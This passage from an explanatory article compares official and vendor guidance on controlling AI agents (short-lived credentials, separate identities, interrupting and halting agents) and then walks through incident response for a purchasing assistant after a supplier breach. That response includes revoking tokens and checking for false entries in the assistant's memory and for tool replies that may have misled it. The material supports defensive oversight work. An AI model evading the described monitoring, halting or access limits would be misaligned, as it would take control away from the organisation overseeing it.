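| Credentials | Expire when the job ends | Short-lived where possible | Short-lived, for one task and resource |
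| Identity | Separate for each agent, with its own keys | Separate for each agent | Separate from the user's but linked to it |
| Network | Human approval for risky outbound connections | Closed by default where possible | Limits on where data can go |
| Stopping an agent | Live monitoring and interruption | Immediate halt, including its link to the model | Stop the task and revoke its access separately |
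| Suitable work | Low-risk and non-sensitive tasks only | Autonomy in proportion to the risk | More ambitious work as controls prove effective |

They agree on most of the mechanisms, and they also agree with David C's 2025 article for the NCSC that instructions to the model are not enough.

The sources differ most on which jobs to give an agent. The agencies want organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether a simpler solution would do. OpenAI, which sells agents, describes one that processes approved invoices but has to stop before renewing a subscription, because renewal would commit the company to a contract. OpenAI also warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push employees towards less supervised tools.

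Read strictly, the joint guidance rules out the clerk's assistant in its present form, because the assistant handles confidential prices and writes to outsiders. But the agencies also recommend approval steps for "high stakes actions", which a low-risk agent wouldn't take, so their advice is not entirely consistent. The incidents so far support their caution about broad access more than a ban on every sensitive task. An assistant that drafts replies from one supplier's file can expose much less than one that can search the whole drive.

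The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) mostly ask questions, such as how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. They plan a practice guide with worked examples, and they name existing standards that might be suitable, including OAuth. The draft received over 600 formal responses, and NIST was still presenting its next steps in November, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

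None of these documents is binding on the clerk's company by itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC's earlier advice, from May, refers to a European technical standard, ETSI EN 304 223. A company has to follow a standard only if a law or contract requires it. Data-protection law is binding, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally gives an organisation that controls personal data 72 hours to notify the regulator once it becomes aware of a breach. A customer can also write duties into a vendor's contract, such as giving prompt notice of any breach and listing the tokens the vendor holds.

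### When a supplier reports a breach

Suppose the freight company emails to say that an intruder has been on its servers since last month. The clerk had let the company's tracking tool read her mailbox for dispatch notices, so the company holds an access token for that mailbox. OpenAI's general order of response is to stop, contain, recover and learn. For the purchasing assistant, that could mean these steps.

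1. The administrator pauses the assistant and switches off the tracking tool. This takes a minute and is easy to undo, so there is no need to confirm the report first.
2. The administrator revokes the freight company's access at the mail provider, since changing the clerk's password may leave the token working. The assistant's own tokens go too, because the tool's replies may have misled it. Someone then tests that the old tokens fail.
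3. The clerk phones the freight company on a number she already had. She checks that the report is genuine and asks when the intrusion began and what the intruder could reach.
4. She holds all payments to new or changed accounts. The intruder may have read her invoice threads and could use them to write a convincing request.
5. The administrator copies the mail, drive and assistant logs before they expire or anyone rebuilds a machine, and looks for what the token read after the intrusion began.
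6. The company cancels every password and key that was in the mailbox, then issues new ones from a clean machine.
7. Someone checks for mail-forwarding rules the clerk didn't create, false entries in the assistant's memory and changes to the order schedule.
8. The company decides whether it has to notify a regulator, and tells any supplier whose prices the intruder may have read. The 72 hours may already be running.
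9. The clerk reconnects the tool with less access. It could receive only the dispatch notices, forwarded from her mailbox, and hold no token at all.

If the freight company had supplied a compromised package, the administrator would also disconnect the assistant's machine and rebuild it before anyone ran Python on it again, because starting Python could start the malware.

If the castings supplier reported that its mailbox had been hijacked, the clerk might have no token to revoke. She would first hold payments to the supplier, and the assistant would stop acting on the supplier's messages until she had confirmed by phone that it was back in control of the mailbox. She would also have to recheck every order and bank detail that had changed since the thief got in.
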